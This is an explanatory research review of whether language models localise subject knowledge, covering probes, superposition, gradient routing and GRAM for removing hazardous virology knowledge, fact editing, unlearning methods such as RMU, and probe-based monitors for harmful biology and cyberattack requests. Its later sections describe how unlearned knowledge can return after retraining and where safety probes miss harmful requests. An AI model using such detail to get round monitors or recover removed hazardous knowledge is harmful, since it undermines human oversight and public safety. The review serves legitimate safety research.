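A model's activations could reveal that a text is about biology even if the model has no biology neurons. Suppose a neuron's average activation is higher on biology than on law by a tenth of its standard deviation. Using that neuron alone, the best classifier would tell the two subjects apart 52% of the time. A probe that adds up the activations of 1,000 such neurons would be right 94% of the time if they vary independently. Real neurons are correlated, so the gain would be smaller. Still, a probe can combine thousands of slight differences, whereas a search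 for neurons with high activation shares finds only strong ones.

### Subjects share most of what a model has to learn

Neuron 1 adds z₁v₁, its activation times its vector, to the output of its feed-forward block. In plain gradient descent, one training step on one token therefore changes the vector by

change in v₁ = −η z₁ g

where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the block's output, and η is the step size. A token on which neuron 1 is inactive leaves v₁ as it was. Two subjects therefore train the same weights to the extent that they activate the same neurons, and English texts about biology and law consist largely of the same common words in the same kinds of sentence.

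We can see how much subjects share by leaving one out of the training data. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did this with children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They scored each model by its compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss) / (all of its training steps)

A model trained without any stories from the topic "A Deadline or Time Limit" scored 0.65 on such stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 65% of the way through training. Because loss falls fast at first and slowly later, the model had made well over 65% of the possible improvement.

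Academic subjects resemble one another less than children's stories do. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia, leaving the biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, out of one model's training data. That model became slightly better at culture, geography and history, because it spent more of its training on them, but worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment. Some of the decline may have occurred because the biology articles also contained facts about medicine.

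Both results show that text on one subject improves predictions on another, as we would expect if the two subjects shared weights. They don't show which neurons are involved. The overlap may shrink as models grow. Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the larger ones fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on subjects missing from their training. They guess that small models mostly learn general features of language, which transfer between subjects, while larger ones learn more subject-specific knowledge. Even so, that knowledge could be stored in neurons that also serve other subjects.

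### More features than neurons

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small networks that represented more features than they had dimensions, which is called superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being about law. The networks gave each feature its own direction, and the directions overlapped.

Two neurons are enough to encode three subjects. Suppose a probe computes a score for each subject from the neurons' activations, z₁ and z₂, and picks the subject with the highest score.

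| Text | z₁ | z₂ | Biology: z₁ − z₂ | Law: z₂ − z₁ | Mathematics: z₁ + z₂ − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 1 | **2** | −2 | −1 |
| Law | 1 | 3 | −2 | **2** | −1 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

The probe identifies every subject correctly, but neither neuron is specific to one subject. Neuron 1 is equally active on biology and mathematics, and its highest activation share is 3/7, or 0.43. If later layers rely on the same three scores, zeroing either neuron makes them misclassify two of the three subjects. They treat every text as law when neuron 1 is zeroed, and as biology when neuron 2 is zeroed.

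Features that share dimensions can interfere with each other. If activations add up, a text about both biology and law produces (3, 1) + (1, 3) = (4, 4), which the probe labels as mathematics. Such errors do little harm when features rarely occur together, and *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that superposition appears when features are sparse in this way. Interference is also much weaker with more dimensions. Two random unit vectors in 1,536 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√1536, or 0.026.

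Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data, and Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the earlier study covered only networks with unlimited training data. The earlier study therefore shows that the arrangement is possible, but not that language models store biology this way. Ablating directions instead of neurons would help test whether they do. If biology and law rely on the same knowledge and computations, not just the same neurons, the damage should spread from one domain to the other whichever directions we remove.

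### Does separate text produce separate neurons?

Armstrong and colleagues propose that domains get separate sets of neurons "where and only where" the training text was modular at the level of tokens. Chinese, English and program code use largely different tokens, so each activates and trains a partly different group of neurons, and these groups specialise over billions of tokens. Questions about respiration and about differential equations are both in academic English, so they train overlapping groups.

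The gradient formula makes this plausible, and the rule matches the contrast Armstrong and colleagues report between languages and subjects. But they studied three fully trained models, did not vary the training text, and tested languages differently from subjects.

The "only where" half of the rule has an apparent counterexample. Han and colleagues' tasks on physical and social reasoning are in ordinary English, yet ablating the neurons for physical reasoning harmed mainly that domain. Shared task formats may account for part of this. If physical reasoning also fits the rule because "floats" and "sinks" seldom appear in stories about emotions, then biology should fit it too, since "enzyme" seldom appears in legal texts.

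Armstrong and colleagues make the testable prediction that languages whose tokens overlap heavily with those of English should have weaker neuron sets than languages in another script. A cleaner test would be to train the same model several times, changing only how many tokens two domains share.

### Training a model to keep subjects apart

Other researchers control which parts of the network learn from which text during training. They aim to make dangerous knowledge, such as virology that could help someone build a weapon, easy to remove. The table gives the main experiment on subject-matter knowledge for each of three methods.

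| Method | Model size | Domain | Part reserved for each domain | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing | 0.7 billion | Virology, through 20 chosen tokens | 80 neurons in each of 8 layers | Loss on general text 0.032 higher after repair |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Biology articles on Wikipedia | 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons per layer | 5% or 6% more computation for the same general performance |
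| GRAM | 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp code | 640 neurons per layer, beside 6,400 shared ones | Up to 10% more active feed-forward parameters |

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method. The model makes its predictions in the usual way, but a mask blocks the error signal from chosen parts of the network as it travels back. In the virology experiment, tokens such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine" trained the reserved neurons in the first eight layers, and what the model learned about related words was also stored there. In another model with 303 million parameters, the researchers routed only the token "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that coordinate included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

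The virology result is weaker than it first appears because zeroing the reserved neurons did not selectively damage performance on virology. It raised the loss by 1.687 on virology text and by 1.939 on general web text. Cloud and colleagues then trained the model for 32 steps on general text to repair it, and for 20 steps on two virology examples to see whether the knowledge would come back. The loss was still 0.182 higher on virology text afterwards, but only 0.032 higher on general text. The reserved neurons did hold something more useful for virology text than for other text, but the rest of the model had also come to depend on them.

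Shilov and colleagues dealt with that dependence during training, using selective gradient masking. Training on biology articles updated only the reserved parts of the model. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved parts to zero.

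At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than models trained on data without biology articles, including one whose training data also lacked articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. One reason is that facts about biology also appear in articles with other labels, and the reserved parts seem to absorb some of them. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of further biology text to relearn biology, as many as the most strictly filtered model. A model edited after training needed 13 million.

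Shilov and colleagues measured this absorption in a smaller experiment. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled, so it could have trained any part of the network. After the ablation, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens.

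GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, comes from Roland and colleagues at the company AE Studio, who worked with Anthropic. It places a small extra module for each domain next to the shared feed-forward block in every layer. The output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + m₃E₃(h_in) + …

where E₁ is the shared block, E₂, E₃ and so on are the modules, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Virology text passes through the shared block and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment. On some batches of general text, the researchers switch on a random module, so that the model learns to handle general text whichever modules are active.

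In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, switching off the module for stories about deadlines gave a compute ratio of 0.61 on that topic, close to the 0.65 of a model trained without those stories. Stories about aliens, whose module stayed on, scored 0.99. The pattern held for every choice of module, a double dissociation between topics. The 44 general topics scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 in models trained on filtered data. The method also came close to filtering in an 800-million-parameter model tested on real subjects.

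Roland and colleagues also found that removing a module raised the loss mainly on a small number of domain-specific terms. In Shilov and colleagues' model, by contrast, the loss rose moderately across biology text in general. If GRAM's pattern is typical, most of a virology text relies on shared weights even in a model with a virology module, and the module localises only what general text does not teach.

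These experiments show that a transformer can keep subjects in separate parts with modest drawbacks, even when all of the text is in English. Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't make localisation impossible. For virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in the shared data and processed them the same way, so the separation is unlikely to depend on format. But they imposed the separation, and their results don't show that a model would develop it in ordinary training.

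Ordinary training may not localise a domain because nothing causes a module to start specialising in it. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data and let the unlabelled text update every part of the network. After they switched off the relevant modules, the model's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which lets unlabelled virology text through. This suggests that once a module has begun to specialise, further learning about its subject is concentrated there, although Roland and colleagues say that they have not confirmed this mechanism.

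The researchers describe their work as preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models that already contain hazardous knowledge. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, while general text trains the original experts with the removable ones blocked. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then fade.

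### The same content in different forms

Howe and Wingate came closer to testing the token-level rule directly, because they varied the tokens and kept the content the same. They made up to eight copies of a vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens, so that "apple" had a different number in each copy, and encoded equal shares of a large collection of web text with each. The copies differed only in their token numbers, so a model could learn English once and use it for all of them.

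The models mostly failed to do so. A 41.9-million-parameter model needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss with eight forms as with one. In a 14.7-million-parameter model, the final loss was 0.154 nats higher with two forms and 0.310 higher with four. The disadvantage appeared at every size tested, up to about a billion parameters. Replacing the second form with random tokens removed it, which suggests that the model had been using capacity to learn the same structure twice.

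This supports part of Armstrong and colleagues' account, since different tokens led to separate learning. It also shows that separate learning can occur even when the content is the same. A model may have a set of neurons for Chinese partly because it did not learn that Chinese and English texts describe the same world. Howe and Wingate found early signs of this in models with 87 to 620 million parameters trained on English and Chinese Wikipedia. Giving the two languages entirely separate vocabularies made little difference to the loss, so the models probably already shared little between the languages.

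Two other results fit the rule less well. When Howe and Wingate gave each word the same starting vector in every form, the penalty disappeared, even though the forms still shared no tokens and training could make the vectors different. Separate tokens alone therefore don't make a model learn each form separately.

The other result concerns facts about 15,000 invented people. A 35-million-parameter model was trained on these facts as short biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. When trained on biographies alone, it completed them with the right fact 83.8% of the time. Adding the questions and answers lowered this to 18.8%, although they contained the same facts in the same vocabulary. When each format had its own vocabulary, the score was 51.5%. If the model had stored each fact once and used it for both formats, adding the questions and answers should have lowered the score only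 slightly. So the two formats competed for the model's capacity even when they shared a vocabulary.

Howe and Wingate measured loss and accuracy but did not ablate neurons, so "parallel representations" is their interpretation of those results. If they are right, a model may hold several copies of a subject's facts, one for each format the facts appeared in during training. Ablating neurons selected with textbook passages could then leave intact the copy used to answer exam questions. Similarly, when Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons for Chinese text generation in two models, the models kept most of their Chinese exam score.

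### Facts that a probe can't find

A model can also have knowledge that a probe fails to read. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They then tested whether a nearly linear probe (a linear classifier plus a small trainable change to the word vectors) could predict each fact at various points in the text.

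When the model was trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, it memorised the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. But before the word immediately preceding the employer's name, the probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, barely better than always guessing the most common one. At that word, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to produce the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, rather than from the person's name alone.

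The model could not use these facts in any other way. Allen-Zhu and Li trained it further on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly, and most of its correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. When the training data instead contained five biographies per person, with varied wording and shuffled sentences, the probe identified all six facts almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them, and accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%.

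The facts and the model's design were the same in both cases. The variety of the text determined whether a probe could read a fact from a name. This experiment concerns individual facts rather than a text's subject, which a few telling words would still reveal. But it means that if a probe fails to read a virus's properties at the virus's name, the model may still have learned them, and a prompt that reproduces the original passage might elicit them.

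Other people's biographies also affected the model's accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people with five varied biographies each and trained the model on questions about only that group. Its accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them had not changed.

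## What does the gap mean for editing and removing knowledge?

Suppose a probe can detect that a question is about virology, but no small set of neurons holds the model's knowledge of virology. Whether this is a problem depends on what we want to change.

To change a single fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, we need a place in the model where an intervention produces the new answer. The change should hold however we word the question, and it shouldn't affect other athletes. That place doesn't have to be where the model stores the old fact.

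To remove a whole domain, we have to delete knowledge that we can't list fact by fact, while keeping related subjects intact. Localisation would help most here, because if virology had its own neurons, we could delete them. But if it shares neurons with the rest of biology, a thorough deletion will damage those other subjects too.

To suppress a domain's outputs, we only have to stop the model from giving useful answers about it. For virology, we need a way to tell virology questions from others, but we don't have to locate the knowledge or remove it from the weights.

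Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. Many editing and unlearning methods first locate the knowledge in the model's weights, then change only those weights. Several groups have tested whether locating the knowledge first helps.

### Tracing a fact and then editing it

The best-known test is by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They studied causal tracing, which estimates where a model's activations carry a fact, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

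1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the word vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and a few neighbouring layers, put back the saved outputs of the feed-forward blocks.
4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns.

The result, as a fraction, is

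tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If restoring some layers raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.4, their tracing effect would be 0.399/0.922, or 0.43.

The editing method they tested most closely is called ROME. It changes the fixed vectors v₁, v₂ and so on in one feed-forward block, adding a multiple of a single new vector u to each. The block's output becomes

f′ = f + (k·z)u

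where z is the list of the block's neuron activations and k is a list of numbers chosen so that k·z is large when the text mentions the subject of the edit. The vector u pushes the model towards the new answer. For example, an edit can make the model say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

ROME's developers chose which layer to edit from causal tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly, and edited each one at nine different layers. They scored each edit by

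rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer.

At layer 6, where ROME usually edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), although edits should have worked best on facts with a large tracing effect there. In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

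These percentages need some care because the average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the layer's predictive power probably comes from edits failing at the last layer. But the researchers found the same pattern with other editing methods, another model and other scores. They also tried other goals, such as erasing the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, so success was far less uniform, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

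The researchers suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the model's score for "Spain", and an edit at layer 6 raises the score for "Sweden" by 12. The model now answers "Sweden", but layers 16 to 20 may still add the 5 for "Spain", in which case the edit hasn't removed the old fact.

This is good evidence that we can't use causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. It covers only short factual prompts, whole layers and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so a finer or different localisation method could still be useful.

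### Successful edits at random places

If an edit can succeed somewhere other than where the model stores a fact, a successful edit is poor evidence that we have found where the fact is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness, which is a behaviour rather than a domain. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

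They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a "truthful" direction to the activations of these heads improved the model's answers far more than doing the same at 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). This looks like strong evidence that the selected heads have a special role in truthfulness.

However, the researchers had used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the directions, so a head with an inaccurate probe would also have a poor direction. They therefore used training to search for the best edit at each set of heads. The best edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output weights of all the attention heads, but so did the best edits at random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each as effective as training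 all the heads' output weights, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

Edits therefore need a random control as much as ablations do, and researchers should optimise the edit separately at each random location. Without that control, the successful edit at the selected heads would have given no reason to suspect that randomly chosen heads would work as well. The selected heads may still be somewhat special, since they had a slight advantage when the model ranked fixed answers instead of writing its own.

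### Does unlearning work better in the right place?

Hase and colleagues didn't know for certain where GPT-J stored its facts, so tracing may have identified the wrong layers. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing in advance where the model would store the knowledge. They used 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors and two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

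They first trained each model on 90% of the questions, updating all of its weights. They then chose a random 10% of the v vectors in the feed-forward blocks and trained only those on the remaining questions. Finally, they tried to make the model forget the questions from the second step by updating either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

The location made no clear difference. The researchers scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention (higher is better). Under a method that treats the unwanted answers as negative examples, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.619 with the correct vectors and 0.625 with the others. No comparison across the four unlearning methods, two models and two scores came close to statistical significance (every p-value was above 0.3). With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

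Lee and colleagues tested three existing methods for finding the right vectors, and all three gave a worse trade-off than choosing vectors at random. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the random choice scored 0.582 and the best of the three methods scored 0.542. The researchers had to adapt two of the methods to work on v vectors, which may have put those two at a disadvantage.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design. They taught 1- and 7-billion-parameter models personal details about invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They split the people into six groups and let each group's data update its own random 5% of the weights in most of the model. They then tested whether unlearning methods could remove the details of people in three groups and keep the rest.

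To test whether a method changed the right weights, the researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the three groups' share changed more, or in a more telling way, than one from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. It still suppressed the addresses almost as well as an "oracle" method, which was given the locations of the weights to change and scored 0.915.

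The oracle's advantage appeared mainly in a later test. The researchers trained the edited models a little further on other people's details and then checked whether the removed email addresses came back. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses. But it was no more resistant than the best existing method for phone numbers and driver's licences, and a third method leaked no phone numbers in the larger model.

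Both studies found that a model can stop giving an answer when we change the wrong weights, but they disagree about whether changing the right ones is better. Their results may differ partly because of what else the right weights held. Lee and colleagues had trained all the weights on the questions to be kept, so the right 10% also held some of that knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues stored information about the people to be forgotten and the people to be kept in separate weights, so restricting the update protected the second group by design. Knowing where the target is may help only if removing that part does selective damage, in the sense used for ablation.

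The tests also differed, because only Boglioni and colleagues checked whether the forgotten answers returned after further training. However, their main comparison doesn't apply the oracle's training objective to an equal number of random weights, so some of the oracle's advantage may come from the objective. All three existing methods changed roughly the wrong weights but leaked very different amounts, which shows that leakage doesn't depend only on location. A fairer test would run Lee and colleagues' experiment and then apply Boglioni and colleagues' further training.

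### A localisation method that seems to help

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice of localisation method explains much of the earlier failure. Causal tracing identifies parts of the model that affect the final answer. These parts may turn an already recalled fact into an answer, and a differently worded question could bypass them. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that first retrieve the fact.

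They worked with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes at each layer to predict an athlete's sport. Where probe accuracy rose sharply from one layer to the next, they inferred that the feed-forward blocks were adding the sport to the athlete's representation. They then trained only those blocks to make the model give a new sport for 16 or 64 of the athletes.

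This uses a probe to help with localisation, but the probe predicts a fact about each athlete, not the domain of the text. It also relies on a sharp rise between layers, which we wouldn't expect for a label like "biology" that is already available from the input words.

On multiple-choice questions, models edited at the retrieval layers chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. The researchers also retrained each model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the old answers when the researchers had edited the retrieval layers, and as much as 63% when they had used causal tracing to choose where to edit. These methods had the same number of trainable weights, so the difference wasn't due to the size of the edit.

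But the retraining result comes only from the athletes. On a second set of miscellaneous facts, the old answers were hard to recover whichever weights the researchers had edited. When they changed the sport of every basketball player to golf, and did the same for the other two sports, editing most locations worked about equally well. This test is the closest their study comes to editing a whole domain. The model may have been able to learn a simple rule, replacing "basketball" with "golf" just before it answered, without changing what it retrieved about each player.

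Guo and colleagues' conclusion is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, since causal tracing did poorly in both studies. It is harder to compare with Lee and colleagues' result, because Guo and colleagues tested the edits in new formats and chose whole blocks by their role, while Lee and colleagues spread the knowledge over random vectors throughout the model that had no such role.

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) give separate evidence in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that the stored vectors matter. They found vectors in two models that appeared to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods mostly suppressed these vectors while the model was running and hardly changed the vectors themselves, which a test of outputs alone would not have shown. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge.

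Training can change which parts of a model matter, so a location found at the start may be out of date by the end. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that gradient-based methods are better at identifying the components that will be important after an update. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats the choice of weights as separate from the unlearning objective and studies whether that choice should change during unlearning.

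### The cost of removing a shared domain

Most of these experiments concern individual facts or invented people. A domain like biology is harder to remove because its knowledge overlaps with that of other subjects. In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 75% of four-option questions correctly in both biology and chemistry, so a loss of 50 points would reduce them to guessing. Researchers remove growing sets of neurons, starting with those most specific to biology, and subtract the effect of removing random neurons.

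| Neurons removed | Localised model: biology loss | Localised model: chemistry loss | Shared model: biology loss | Shared model: chemistry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 3% | 45 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 40 | 32 |

If we can accept a loss of 5 points in chemistry, we can remove from the localised model all the biology knowledge that this test measures. In the shared model, we would have to stop after removing somewhat more than 1% of the neurons, and most of the biology knowledge would remain.

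Removing the first neurons from the shared model lowers its biology score four times as much as its chemistry score. Increasing the share removed from 3% to 10% lowers biology by another 20 points and chemistry by another 22, because the neurons that mainly served biology are already gone. Modest selective damage from removing a small set, such as Armstrong and colleagues found for academic subjects, therefore doesn't mean that removing a larger set would remove the subject cleanly.

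Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether separating a domain makes it easier to remove. They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, using selective gradient masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. Shilov and colleagues used this method to direct biology into reserved parts of a model. Wybitul and colleagues kept the reserved parts in their models and applied three ordinary unlearning methods that used no information about how each model was trained.

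They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. With two of the three unlearning methods, the loss on unrelated text rose about four times less in the models with the most separate biology than in the ordinary model. With the third, it rose only 1.3 times less, and the margins of error overlapped. In every case, the loss rose more on medicine, chemistry and earth science than on unrelated subjects. The methods trained on unrelated text to protect it, but not on these neighbouring subjects.

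This is the most direct evidence that the arrangement of a domain affects how much damage removing it causes, because the data and unlearning methods were the same for every model. It doesn't show which aspect of the arrangement matters. Masking changed the distance between the activations for biology and other text in the last layer, which the researchers measured, but it also moved biology knowledge into particular weights. Either change could have reduced the damage. If the distance between activations were enough, domains that a probe can easily separate might be easier to remove, even if their knowledge isn't localised. Testing this would require an experiment that changes the activations but not the location of the knowledge.

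If a model has already been trained in the usual way, we have to accept how its knowledge is arranged or train it further. Methods such as GRAM separate the knowledge by domain in advance.

### Disrupting activations without finding the knowledge

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't try to find a domain's knowledge. Researchers choose a layer and two collections of text, one from the domain to be forgotten and one from material to be kept. They then train the model to produce meaningless activations at that layer on the first collection and its usual activations on the second. Leaving out some details, training minimises

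‖h_forget − cu‖² + α‖h_keep − h_keep,original‖²

where h is an activation at the chosen layer, u is a random direction, c sets its length and α sets how strongly to protect the other text. As Wybitul and colleagues describe it, the training updates only the feed-forward weights of that layer and the two before it.

Suppose the chosen layer is layer 7 and the question is about a virus. RMU trains layers 5 to 7 to replace the useful activation with something close to cu, so the later layers no longer receive the information needed to identify the question's topic. The facts about viruses stored in those later layers are still there, because RMU never changed those layers' weights.

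To do this, the updated layers have to respond differently to the two kinds of text. RMU therefore depends on the model distinguishing the domain, which is close to what a domain probe tests, and doesn't require the domain's knowledge to be in one place. This fits Lee and colleagues' results, in which RMU did about equally well whether it updated the vectors that held the target knowledge or other vectors. RMU can also cause little damage elsewhere. In Wybitul and colleagues' models, it affected unrelated text about a hundred times less than one of the other methods did.

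Knowledge suppressed in this way can often be recovered. That makes RMU better suited to suppressing a domain's outputs than to removing its knowledge.

Deleting a probe's direction is a weaker intervention of the same general kind, because it may hide the label "virology" while leaving the model able to recall the facts.

### Checks on an edit

An edit can change an answer without changing the stored knowledge, so testing it on the original prompt is not enough. Five further checks cover the main ways an edit can fail.

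An edit should still hold when the prompt is reworded. Hase and colleagues reworded each prompt and put unrelated text in front of it, and Guo and colleagues switched to multiple-choice questions. Changing the format is the harder test, because an edit may have affected only the part of the model that completes one kind of sentence. When researchers try to remove a whole domain, they should also test the model on facts they didn't use during unlearning.

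Neighbouring subjects should keep their accuracy. For single facts, Hase and colleagues compare the probability p of the new answer on a similar subject before and after the edit:

neighbourhood score = 1 − |p_after − p_before| / (0.5 + |p_before − 0.5|)

If an edit about Paris raises the probability of the same false answer for Marseille from 0.1 to 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or 0.67. The denominator, 0.9, is the largest change possible from the starting value of 0.1. When we remove knowledge of biology, the neighbours are subjects like medicine and chemistry. We should report their results separately, because an average over all other subjects would hide the damage.

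The model's general ability needs a separate test, because a model that has become worse at everything will appear to have forgotten biology. This test could measure loss on ordinary text or accuracy on a broad exam that excludes the target subject. In Boglioni and colleagues' email experiment, the existing method that was best at making the model forget also reduced its general performance the most.

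Researchers should also train a new probe on the edited model. If the goal was to remove knowledge, the probe should look for the removed facts, because a probe that still recognises biology questions doesn't show that the edit failed. Guo and colleagues trained probes on athletes whose sports they had left alone and applied them to the edited athletes. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still read the original sport from the early layers almost every time, even though the models had learned to give a different answer. If a probe can't find the removed facts, that is weaker evidence that they are gone, as Allen-Zhu and Li's memorised biographies showed.

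Finally, researchers should check whether the knowledge returns after ordinary further training. Retraining on half of the removed facts and testing on the other half works only if the halves are independent. Guo and colleagues didn't use this test after changing every basketball player's sport to golf, because a model that relearns the true sport of half the players can reasonably infer it for the rest. For a domain like biology, some relearning will always come from general knowledge, so the best comparison is a model of the same design that never trained on the domain. If the edited model relearns biology much faster than the comparison model, the edit didn't remove all of the knowledge.

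## What does the gap mean for monitoring a model?

A monitor is a program that checks a model's inputs, outputs or activations while people use the model, and flags anything concerning. The flag might block an answer or send the conversation to a more careful classifier or a person. A domain probe may be enough if we only want to flag virology questions. Its score has to rise reliably when a question is about virology, but the model doesn't have to store its virology knowledge in one place or use the signal that the probe reads.

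### What a topic monitor can't tell us

A model's activations can show that a question is about virology even when the model can't answer it, so a topic monitor can't measure the model's virology knowledge or show whether an attempt to remove it worked. The unlearning method RMU, described in the previous section, pushes the activations for all virology texts towards one random direction. This might make virology texts easier to detect with a new probe than they were before. A probe trained before the edit might stop working, but only because the activations have changed.

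A monitor can detect a user's intent only as far as the text reveals it. If a student and someone planning an attack have word-for-word identical conversations with a model, its activations are essentially the same for both, so no probe can tell them apart.

### A biology detector that flags mostly harmless questions

The difference between topic and intent matters a lot in practice because harmful requests are rare. As an invented example, suppose people send a model a million messages a day, of which 20,000 are about biology and 20 of those ask for help causing harm. A detector flags 95% of biology messages, harmful or not, and 1% of all other messages.

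| Kind of message | Sent | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, harmful | 20 | 19 |
| Biology, harmless | 19,980 | 18,981 |
| Other subjects | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 28,800 |

The detector is right about the topic of 98.9% of the messages. But the probability that a flagged message is harmful is

P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag) = 0.95 × 0.00002 / 0.0288 = 0.00066

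or about 1 in 1,500. A perfect biology detector would flag 20,000 messages, 20 of them harmful, so even perfect recognition of the topic would only raise this to 1 in 1,000.

The detector is still useful as a filter. Suppose a slower classifier reads only the messages the detector flags, and itself flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 17 harmful messages and 29 harmless ones while reading less than 3% of the traffic.

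OpenAI uses a filter of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a fast first classifier that decides only whether content is related to biology. The content it picks out then goes through checks that use more compute.

### Probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Other developers train their probes to detect harmful requests directly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one middle layer while the model processes the user's input. Google drew on the results for the probes it has since added to public versions of Gemini.

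The test data included hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. The table compares the error rates, in percent, of a plain linear probe, the probe that the researchers selected for further study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the request.

| Type of error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
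|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| Missed harmful requests, short prompts | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Missed harmful requests, very long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 6.18 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

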